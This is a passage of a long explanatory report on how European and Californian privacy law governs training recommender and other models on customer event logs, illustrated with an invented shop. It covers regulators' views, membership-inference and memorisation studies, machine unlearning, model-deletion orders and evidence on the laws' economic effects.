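The business sends the agency only a brief summary, including the number of assessments, the categories of data involved and an executive's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out the assessments. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full reports, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) points out, and the business then has 30 days to provide them. Fernhill can reuse its European impact assessment if it adds anything California requires that the assessment lacks.

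Separate rules will require businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions to notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the technology reached its decision. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. These rules don't cover Fernhill's purchase model either.

### Why the agency dropped "artificial intelligence"

The agency's formal proposal of November 2024 would have required risk assessments for more kinds of AI training and for profiling for behavioural advertising, including advertising based on activity within a company's own site. That might have covered Fernhill's recommendations. The proposal would also have applied the ADMT rules, including the opt-out, to some uses of personal information for training.

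The agency cut these provisions in May 2025, along with every use of the term "artificial intelligence". It adopted the final text that July, according to its page on the rulemaking, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*. It said it dropped the term to simplify implementation. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, it added that the rules can still apply to personal information processed by AI, whether or not they mention AI.

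One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI to claim an exemption. The agency replied that AI counts as ADMT if it meets the definition. The removal of the wider training provisions had a larger effect, because a company can now train many commercial models on Californians' personal information without a risk assessment, provided it doesn't sell or share the information and avoids sensitive data.

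Other commenters argued that the narrower definition of ADMT would let companies escape the rules by adding a token human reviewer, and that people tend to trust automated results too much. The agency answered that a reviewer must actually analyse the output, which takes time and resources. Some businesses complained that even the narrower definition would cover routine software.

### Disclosing training data under AB 2013

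A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the law covers systems released since 2022 and made available to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers had to post the information by 1 January 2026 and must do so again before releasing a new system or a substantial modification.

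They must summarise the datasets they used and disclose, among other things, whether they used synthetic data generation and whether the datasets include personal information as the CCPA defines it. The law doesn't expressly require them to say whose personal information it was, or which real records the synthetic data came from, so an individual may learn very little from the disclosures.

The law applies only to AI that can generate synthetic content, such as text or images, resembling its training data, according to Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024). A model that ranks existing products by probability doesn't obviously do this. A model that generates artificial shopping sessions probably does, but Fernhill wouldn't have to post anything if it used that model only internally. If Fernhill trained a shopping chatbot on customers'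 searches and put the chatbot on its public site, it would probably have to publish a summary of the training data.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law, relying on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues, and criticised xAI for relying on generalisations and hypothetical examples (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He did not rule that the law is constitutional (Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

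### What California has enforced

California's enforcers have mostly pursued companies that passed behavioural data to advertisers or handled opt-outs badly. Besides the FedEx and Lyft cases described earlier, they include:

| Company | Date | Amount | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | March 2025 | $632,500 | Demanded too much information from people opting out, and could not produce contracts with advertising companies |
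| Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer | May 2025 | $345,178 | Its opt-out tool did not work for 40 days |
| Healthline, a health website | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Shared revealing article titles with advertisers, and failed to honour opt-outs |
| Tractor Supply, a rural retailer | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Its opt-out form did not stop tracking, and it ignored browser signals |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Did not apply opt-outs across all of a customer's devices and streaming services |

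None of these cases concerned model training, but Healthline is relevant because the Attorney General relied on purpose limitation as well as the failed opt-outs. Some of the article titles suggested that the reader already had a diagnosis, and he argued that readers would not expect the site to share such information with advertisers. The same reasoning could apply to a shop that used orders for health products to train an unrelated commercial model.

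The cases may concentrate on opt-outs partly because opt-out failures are easier for investigators to see. Anyone can send an opt-out signal from a browser and check whether a site still contacts advertisers. Training happens on a company's own servers, so an investigator would usually need a complaint, an insider or a demand for documents to discover it. The lack of a training case among these examples is therefore weak evidence that companies comply.

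### Could federal law override California's rules?

No federal law currently replaces the CCPA. The main recent attempt is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would replace 22 state privacy laws with one national standard, according to IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Supporters say this would make compliance easier for small businesses, while critics say it would weaken stronger state laws such as California's. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that backers promoted the bill at a House hearing in June as an American alternative to European regulation.

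If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported in September that experts saw almost no chance of Congress passing a privacy law this year.

The federal government has also been trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since, and argues that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override the statute or a court could strike it down. AB 2013 looks more exposed to this campaign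 than the CCPA's general rules on notice and sale, because it regulates AI developers directly.

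## Does the law still apply once the model has been trained?

Training on Fernhill's log produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the model uses to make predictions. The file doesn't list searches or purchases. If nobody can realistically recover information about a customer from it, the file is anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to storing or running the model. If somebody can, Fernhill holds personal data for as long as it keeps the model, and customers keep their rights over those data. European regulators disagree about how often such recovery is possible. California has amended its definition of personal information to mention AI systems, but the new wording leaves much unclear about when a trained model counts as personal information.

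### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Fernhill would have to show that two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone could extract her personal data from the model itself, for example after copying the weights;
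- that someone could obtain them by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

A statistical guess about her can count as personal data even if it is wrong.

Some models fail this test by design. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate her voice. Many recommenders have a similar problem, because they learn a row of numbers summarising each customer's tastes and store it under her account code. As long as Fernhill can match those codes to names, it would struggle to call such a model anonymous. A model that learns only from sessions, with numbers for products but none for customers, has a better chance of passing.

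The EDPB accepts that a regulator may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download. Fernhill's model is in between, since the weights stay on Fernhill's servers but every visitor sees the recommendations.

Fernhill needs evidence to support a claim that its model is anonymous. The EDPB expects regulators to look at how a company chose and reduced its training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks in testing. Passing those tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If a regulator can't confirm from Fernhill's documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that Fernhill has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

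### Hamburg's opposite view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that large language models store no personal data. These models split text into short pieces called tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights record how strongly tokens go together in various contexts. The authority considers an IP address or a vehicle number personal data because its function is to point to someone or something, which a token like "ller" does not do.

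Researchers have made language models reproduce personal details from their training data. The Hamburg DPA answers that this usually takes a targeted attack, considerable expertise and access to the original data to check the result. Such an attack may therefore require disproportionate effort or even be illegal. If so, it would not count as a means of identification under the *Breyer* test. On this view, a customer can ask a company to correct or erase a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but has no rights over the model itself.

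The argument is weaker for event logs. Hamburg's data protection authority limited it to language models, and a model trained on events often treats a whole product as one token. The word fragment "ller" could belong to thousands of words, but a sequence such as kettle-4502, a descaler and a bath rail is already part of someone's history. Fernhill also has the training data, which an outside attacker would lack.

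The EDPB says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Regulators are supposed to take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, so Hamburg's paper is now risky for a company to rely on. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since said that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### AB 1008 in California

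California's AB 1008 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The law amended the CCPA to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". These include compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

An earlier draft of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead. By July 2024, when the California Privacy Protection Agency described the bill in a memo, legislators had changed the wording to refer to systems rather than weights. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, point out that the law doesn't define a "system", which could include the interface and filters around a model. A company might therefore argue that a filter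 keeps its system outside the definition, even if the weights alone would reveal personal information.

Fernhill's purchase model ranks products for a customer. That ranking could count as an inference about her preferences, so the CCPA, read literally, could cover the model. But the legislators were mainly worried about generative AI repeating Californians' details from its training data, whereas Fernhill's model computes its ranking from what the customer is doing now.

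Whether a model contains personal information could affect licensing as well as deletion requests. Francis and colleagues note that if it does, licensing the model could carry the same obligations as licensing a database. Fernhill might then have to honour opt-outs from sale before it supplied its model to another shop.

### Can an attacker tell who was in the training data?

The European and Californian tests both depend on what people can extract from a model. The most common way to measure this is membership inference, an attack in which someone tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data.

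Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, designed an attack for someone who sees only the recommendations. The attacker knows which items a person has bought or rated and which items the system recommends to her. The attack then works as follows:

1. From a separate set of ratings, the attacker computes a list of numbers for each item, so that items with similar audiences get similar numbers.
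2. He averages the numbers for the items in her history, averages those for her recommendations, and subtracts one from the other. A small difference suggests that the system knows her tastes.
3. He trains an imitation of the recommender, a "shadow" model, on data of his own. Because he chose its training data, he knows which users were members.
4. He trains a classifier to separate the shadow model's members from its non-members, and applies it to the real system.

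Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker knew the recommender's algorithm and had data much like its training data, the AUC reached 0.998 on MovieLens-1M, a public set of one million film ratings.

The attack can fail if the attacker imitates the wrong algorithm. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no imitation. The attacker opens a new, empty account and notes which popular items the system recommends to it. If the target's recommendations look more like her own history than like those popular items, the attacker concludes that she was in the training data. This took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with about 129 seconds for the older attack.

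| What the attacker knows about the recommender | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its algorithm and the kind of data it learned from | Zhang and colleagues, Amazon music ratings | AUC 0.926 |
| The kind of data, but he imitates the wrong algorithm | Zhang and colleagues, same target | AUC as low as 0.513 |
| Neither | The 2021 attack as Chi and colleagues re-ran it on MovieLens-1M | About 50% accuracy in most settings |
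| Neither, but he can open an empty account | Chi and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | 79% to 99% accuracy |

Zhang and colleagues had reported better results for an attacker who knew neither, including an AUC of 0.71 in one case, so the result in the third row depends on the set-up.

These numbers probably overstate the risk to Fernhill's customers. In both studies, the system personalised recommendations for members and showed everyone else only bestsellers, so the attacks largely detected personalisation. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that modern recommenders often personalise for newcomers too. If a Fernhill customer opts out of training but the model still uses her current session, she will see kettles after looking at kettles, and the attack may wrongly count her as a member.

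The attacker also needs to know much of a person's history already. An attacker who succeeds against Fernhill learns little more than that the person shops there, but a successful attack on a recommender trained only on patients with one disease would reveal a diagnosis. Researchers have also described attacks that look for a single purchase in the training data. These can reveal more, but the attacker has to separate the effect of that purchase from the effect of everything else the person bought.

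One defence trains the recommender to make members and non-members look alike. According to He and colleagues, it improved protection by up to 37.8% but made the recommendations up to 12.7% worse.

### Can a language model recite the log?

A model that recited someone's records would be a more serious problem than one that revealed only that her records were in the training data. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested nine general language models for recitation in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* They gave each model a few sample rows from MovieLens-1M, then an ID number, and checked whether it completed the row exactly.

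GPT-4o recovered 80.76% of the film titles, 16.52% of the user profiles (gender, age, occupation and postcode) and 9.37% of the links between users and films. The profiles are the most troubling result because nobody can work out a user's postcode from an ID number.

Later results cast doubt on the figures for users. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) tested two small Llama models with automatically refined prompts. They recovered far more titles than before, up to 26% from the larger model, but fewer than 0.1% of user profiles and ratings. Di Palma and colleagues had reported recovering 11% to 13% of profiles from the same two models.

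Colacicco and colleagues also examined the smaller model's internal activity while it processed true and false statements about the dataset. This activity separated real film titles from invented ones with at least 92% accuracy, but was barely better than chance on users and ratings. So access to the model's internals didn't help with the personal part of the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), a third team gave three open models all but the last of a user's MovieLens interactions, and the models named the last one in 0.03% to 0.22% of cases.

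MovieLens is also unusually easy to memorise, because it has been public for years and general language models may have been trained on many copies of it. Fernhill's log is private, so no model would be trained on it unless Fernhill did so itself.

Kim, Kumar and colleagues studied that situation more directly in *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026). They fine-tuned language models on shopping sequences from Amazon reviews, then checked how often the top five recommendations were products that, in the training data, had commonly followed an item in the customer's history. The language models relied on such pairs more than an older type of recommender did, and making the models larger had no clear effect.

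Most of these pairs are harmless. Thousands of people buy football socks after football boots, so that pair identifies none of them. But if only one customer ever bought a certain book stand right after a certain bath rail, a model that reproduces the pair reproduces part of her history, though not her name. Kim and colleagues didn't test for this. Before training, Fernhill could reduce the risk by removing pairs shared by fewer than, say, ten customers.

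The evidence that a session model with no rows for individual customers leaks data is fairly weak. That doesn't prove the model is anonymous, because the EDPB's test protects every person in the data, including the customer with the most unusual purchases. A model with an average recall of 0.1% could still reproduce a few people's records in full.

### One deletion request, from log to weights

Suppose the customer who bought kettle-4502 asks Fernhill to erase her data. Under the GDPR, she has this right if, for example, she has withdrawn her consent or successfully objected to the training, or if Fernhill processed the data unlawfully. Fernhill has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. Under the CCPA, a Californian can ask without giving a reason, and Fernhill has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90. Fernhill could try to keep some of her data under the CCPA's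 exception for internal uses that a customer would expect.

| Where her data are | What Fernhill does if no exception applies |
|---|---|
| Raw event log | Deletes her rows, or makes them truly anonymous |
| Order records | Keeps what tax law requires, and stops using it for training |
| Derived features | Deletes labels such as "price-sensitive" and any row of numbers the model keeps for her account |
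| Stored training sets | Deletes the examples made from her sessions, and tells vendors with copies to do the same |
| Next training run | Builds the new training set without her |
| Existing weights | Depends on whether they still contain personal data |

Anonymous totals, such as the 2,000 people who viewed both products, can stay.

The weights are harder to deal with because her purchases slightly changed the same numbers that everyone else's purchases changed. The GDPR gives her no right over the model if it is anonymous, but otherwise Fernhill may have to remove the influence of her data. The EDPB mentions techniques for removing or suppressing personal data after training as possible safeguards, but it doesn't say that they satisfy an erasure request.

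California's legislators seem to have intended a less demanding requirement. Francis and colleagues describe an August 2024 legislative analysis of AB 1008, which suggests that a company could comply by filtering the system's inputs and outputs, leaving the person's data out of the training set, fine-tuning the model, or changing its weights directly. Filtering is the cheapest option, but a filter that blocks a person's details has to store them, so the company keeps the information that person wanted deleted.

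### Three ways to make a model forget

The surest way is to train a new model without her records. Suppose one training run costs Fernhill €2,000 and 600 European customers a year ask for deletion. Retraining after every request would cost €1.2 million a year. Retraining once a month, leaving out everyone who has asked since the last run, would cost €24,000 a year, and a shop with a changing catalogue would probably retrain that often anyway. For a small purchase model, routine retraining therefore mostly solves the problem of the weights, as long as Fernhill also deletes the old versions. The problem is much harder for a developer whose training run costs millions.

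A second method is to prepare for deletion in advance. The developer divides the customers into groups, or shards, trains a separate small model on each, and combines the models' predictions. When a customer asks for deletion, only the model trained on her shard needs retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues, who introduced the approach in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), reported that it removed records 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping histories.

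With ten shards, Fernhill would pay about €200 per request, or €120,000 a year. That is a tenth of the cost of retraining the whole model for each request, but five times the cost of retraining it once a month. Combining shards with monthly runs saves almost nothing. If 50 customers a month ask for deletion, the chance that a given shard holds none of their records is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Fernhill would therefore have to retrain all ten shards in roughly 19 months out of 20.

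Sharding can also make recommendations worse, because each small model is trained on only some customers' data and misses patterns that cross the shards. RecEraser, a version for recommenders, preserves more of these patterns by putting similar customers in the same shard. More shards still mean less retraining for each deletion but weaker recommendations. Exact methods also require the developer to keep the remaining customers' training data, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's limits on storage.

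The third method, approximate unlearning, changes the existing weights without retraining. Some techniques estimate how much a person's data moved each weight and reverse the change. Others train the model a little further, either on the remaining customers' data or to make it worse at predicting the deleted purchases. These techniques are faster and work on models not designed for deletion, but they come with no guarantee, and He and colleagues note that researchers have questioned how well they protect privacy.

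*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), which tested several kinds of approximate unlearning on language models, gives one reason to doubt that such methods fully remove what a model has learned. Models still retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when the unlearning was designed to preserve their other abilities. That figure rose to 83% when the weights were stored less precisely, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. The tests used text, so the percentages may not carry over to purchase models. Still, a developer that uses approximate unlearning should test the version it deploys.

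### When the training was unlawful

Suppose Fernhill's script recorded scrolling by customers who had clicked "reject", and Fernhill trained its model on that data. The EDPB says a regulator could fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator could order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

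The order has to be proportionate. The regulator would consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, how much data it involved, and whether a lesser remedy such as retraining would work. If Fernhill stored each customer's consent with her events, it can remove the events it used unlawfully and retrain the model. Otherwise, the regulator has a stronger reason to order Fernhill to delete everything.

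Whether anyone may go on using the model is a separate matter. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios:

| Scenario | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the company that trained it uses it | The regulator decides case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts against it |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | The second company should have checked, in proportion to the risk, that the training was lawful |
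| The model is anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its use |

A shop that buys a ready-made recommender falls under the second scenario if the model contains personal data. It should ask where the events came from, and would have little excuse if a regulator or court had already found the training unlawful. The Hamburg regulator is more lenient. In its view, a breach during training never makes it unlawful to use a language model.

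The last row appears to let a company benefit from breaking the law by training on data it had no right to use and then making the model anonymous. The EDPB partly closes this gap. Regulators can still act against the original training, and their corrective measures can include erasing the model. But they would have to justify erasing a model that no longer contains anyone's data, and a company could argue that a fine was enough.

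### The Avast case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used this kind of deletion as a remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC acts under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't have to show that a model contains personal data. It reasons that a company shouldn't keep what it built from data it obtained wrongfully.

The case closest to event logs concerns Avast, which makes antivirus software and browser extensions. According to the FTC's complaint, Avast had collected its users' browsing records since at least 2014 while promising that its products would protect them from online tracking. Its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the records to more than 100 companies and had amassed more than eight petabytes of them by 2020. A record could show the page address, the exact time, the device and browser type, the user's approximate location,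 and a code that stayed the same for each browser.

Avast said it had removed identifying information before passing the records on. The FTC alleged this was inadequate because the codes let buyers follow individual browsers over time. In a sample of 100 records, the agency found visits to a study of breast cancer symptoms, a half-completed application for student aid, and a dating site whose address included the visitor's member ID.

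Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020 after press reports about its sales of browsing data. Avast settled with the FTC in February 2024 for $16.5 million. The order, which became final that June, bans Avast from selling or licensing browsing data from its own products for advertising. Avast also had to delete the browsing records it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from them. By then Jumpshot had been closed for four years, so the order could do little about how Jumpshot's clients had already used the data.

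The Czech data protection authority fined Avast 351 million crowns, about €14 million, over the same business. It found that in 2019 Avast had passed on the pseudonymised browsing histories of about 100 million users without a legal basis, and it too rejected the claim that the data were anonymous.

### Other orders to delete models

The FTC had imposed similar terms before and has done so since:

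| Company | Year | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | 2019 | Data it took from Facebook users, and algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Face-recognition models built from users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Algorithms built from data about children whose parents had not agreed |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Customers' face images, and algorithms built from them |
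| Gravy Analytics, a data broker | 2025 | Location histories, and data products developed from them |

Regulators elsewhere have started to do the same. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy commission ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money in their accounts. Another payment company, Kakao Pay, had sent Alipay the records of about 40 million users without their consent.

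Most of the FTC's orders are settlements that companies accepted without a full trial, so they are weak evidence of how far a court would let the agency go. Most also concern data that a company obtained secretly or deceptively. A shop that told customers about its training and made an honest mistake in its balancing test would be a much less obvious target. But Fernhill is a Californian company under the FTC's jurisdiction. If it promised in its privacy policy not to train on browsing records and did so anyway, the agency could seek deletion of the purchase model even if nobody could extract any customer's data from it.

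## How much do these laws restrict training in practice?

Economists have fairly good evidence that the GDPR reduced the amount of data European companies store and track. There is much less evidence that models got worse as a result, and one study that measured purchase predictions directly found no significant harm. A common view is still that European developers build worse models than their American rivals because the GDPR deprives them of data. Another is that the largest companies train on people's behaviour anyway and the rules mostly burden smaller firms.

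### European firms stored less data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) is the broadest study. It uses a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much each customer stored and computed, though not what the data were. It compares about 16,300 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,400 that used only American ones. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other, so trends that affect both equally, such as the general growth of cloud computing, cancel out.

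| European firms relative to American firms | First year of the GDPR | Second year, to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | 12.9% less | 25.7% less |
| Computing | 7.8% less | 15.4% less |

The percentages are logarithmic approximations, and converting the 25.7% exactly gives about 23%. Storage may have grown on both sides of the Atlantic, but more slowly in Europe, so the percentages don't show that European firms deleted a quarter of their data.

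Demirer and colleagues argue that the fall in computing means firms weren't just deleting data they never used. That is plausible, but the lost data may still have mattered little. In the earlier invented example, discarding nine months of Fernhill's log would sharply cut its storage and computing but make its model only one percentage point worse.

Manufacturers reduced their storage most, by about 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms. One explanation the researchers offer is that data are less essential to manufacturers.

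Demirer and colleagues also estimate that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive to hold, counting security, handling customers' requests and possible penalties. Because data are a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, or about €18 billion a year across the European firms in the industries studied. This estimate leaves out products that firms never built because of the law, and these may be the larger loss for AI.

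### Fewer visitors, but no clear loss of accuracy

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a company whose work closely resembles Fernhill's project. The company tracks visitors on travel websites and predicts whether each one will buy. They compared its data for April to July 2018 from major European countries with its data for the same period from countries outside the GDPR.

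After the GDPR took effect, the company observed 12.5% fewer cookies in Europe, but the share of visitor codes that it saw again later rose by 8%, so it could follow the remaining visitors for longer. The researchers' main explanation is that many of the people who refused tracking had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies. Someone who deletes her cookies after every visit appears in the log as a new person each time, which creates many short, misleading histories. If she refuses tracking instead, the company no longer records those histories.

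The company judged its predictions mainly by AUC, which here measures how well the model separates buyers from non-buyers. AUC rose by 0.012, a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. The average squared error got significantly worse, which Aridor and colleagues attribute mainly to a rise in the proportion of visitors who bought something, to which the model had not yet adjusted.

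Losing an eighth of a large log may do little damage. Suppose a shop uses its log to estimate how many kettle buyers also buy a descaler, and the true rate is 10%. With 40,000 kettle buyers, the typical random error is 0.15 percentage points. Losing an eighth of those buyers at random raises it to 0.16 points. With only 400 kettle buyers, the same loss raises the error from 1.5 points to 1.6. The relative increase is the same, but the smaller shop's estimate was already poor.

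However, people who refuse tracking are not a random sample. The study measured predictions only for visitors the company could still track, so it can't show how well the model would have worked for those who refused. It also covers only about two months after the law took effect, when many sites did not fully comply. A site that now offers a proper "reject" button might lose data on far more than 12.5% of its visitors.

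### A third of apps disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic result. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concludes that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. Using an economic model, it estimates that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

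These numbers are much less reliable than those from the cloud study because there is no good comparison group. The GDPR applies to any developer with European users, so apps that it didn't affect are hard to find, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. They mostly had to compare the store before and after May 2018. A change around that time in Google's rules for which apps may stay in its store could produce a similar pattern.

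Their survey of 650 German developers gives some independent support. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the market, so it may understate the effect, but it doesn't establish that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. Few of those apps probably trained models on their users' events.

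### What the studies leave out

All three studies measure the GDPR's effects before the recent boom in generative AI. The cloud study also excludes firms with data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, so it leaves out most of the companies that train the largest models. Storage, cookies and apps are at best indirect measures of how much useful training data a developer has.

The effects of California's law are harder to measure because it took effect in January 2020, just before the pandemic changed how people shopped and worked. Demirer and colleagues cite two early studies with mixed results. Canayaz and colleagues (2022) found that companies with voice-controlled AI products became less profitable relative to their peers after the CCPA, especially if they had a weak customer base. Doerr and colleagues (2023) found that online lenders gained mortgage applications relative to banks, which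 suggests that people may share data more willingly when they have some control over it. Neither study tested whether a model trained on Californians' events became less accurate.

A more direct test would be to train the same model on the same log several times, each time removing the events that a particular rule prohibits using. A large shop could do this in-house, although in Europe it would need a legal basis for training on the full log.

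### Later launches in Europe

Some large companies have released AI products or started training on user data later in the EU than elsewhere:

| Product or practice | Start elsewhere | Start in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 |
| LinkedIn's use of members' data to train generative AI | By September 2024 | November 2025 |

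Privacy law contributed to all three delays. The Irish regulator raised concerns about Bard before its planned launch. In June 2024, it asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. Meta then held back its assistant, and started the training in May 2025 after the Cologne court refused to stop it. LinkedIn began with an opt-out in the United States and excluded EU members, but later extended a similar arrangement to them.

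In each case the company went ahead after some months. This suggests the GDPR has delayed large companies more than it has stopped them, though a delay of a year or more matters in a field that moves this fast. The examples mostly concern posts and profiles, not private clickstreams.

### Training on user interactions by default

AI companies have their own event logs of what people type, what the model answers and what users do with the result. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. Searches can be used the same way, and in July Euronews' *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?* (2026) explained how to opt out.

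Some companies have recently changed their terms to get more of this data. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic can use their conversations to train its models. If they agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, has used interactions with its coding assistant Copilot for training unless the user opts out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. The data include prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names and feedback. The change doesn't affect students and teachers who use the Pro plan for free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

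GitHub says that users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in tests with data from Microsoft employees. The claim is plausible because a log of accepted and rejected suggestions shows directly which ones were useful, although GitHub wants more data and so has a reason to make it.

Both companies exempt their business customers. This is more likely because businesses negotiate contracts and worry about trade secrets than because of privacy law, since an employee's prompts can be personal data too. For many users, account type may matter as much as where they live.

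Companies can also arrange an opt-out more easily for prompts than for a shop's detailed clickstream. The cookie rule requires consent for a script that records scrolling, but generally not for receiving prompts, because users send those to the company themselves. A chatbot company can therefore claim a legitimate interest in most of its best data, while a shop can't for some of its most detailed events.

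What users can refuse depends partly on where they live. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026), a journalist checked Meta's privacy settings through connections in different countries. She found a form for objecting to Meta AI's use of her information when she connected from London, but not from the United States. When she tried to use the form, she was rejected, possibly because her accounts are American.

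Meta also had to retreat on its terms for business accounts. In October 2026 it announced terms that would let it use content from businesses' websites to develop and train its products. News publishers objected, and a Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms. In early November Meta put them on hold everywhere, according to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026). The dispute was about published content, so it is little evidence about event logs, but it shows that public pressure can stop a plan even in countries where no court has intervened.

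### Meta's recording of its own staff

Companies that want to train agents to use computers need records of people clicking, typing and choosing from menus. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would collect such records from their work computers. Its tool, the Model Capability Initiative, logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

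Meta did not install its employee-recording tool on the computers of staff in Europe. Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, writes that EU privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance. No court has ruled on the tool, but Meta would have had trouble finding a legal basis. Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, which makes their consent doubtful, and constant recording would weigh heavily against the company in a balancing test. The CCPA has covered employees since 2023, so Meta's staff in California could ask what it held about them, but they had no general right to refuse the recording.

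Excluding European computers did not keep out all European data. On 29 May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites and would capture emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to American staff. Meta had also told employees that it would separate the data from employees' identities, so that nobody could look up or delete one person's records. That could conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure if the records can still identify people, for instance through the text of a message.

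A lawyer at noyb told Reuters that feeding a work chat into an AI model was incompatible with the employer's original purpose for collecting the chat. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". This is a weak answer, because the GDPR also applies to personal data that a company collects incidentally.

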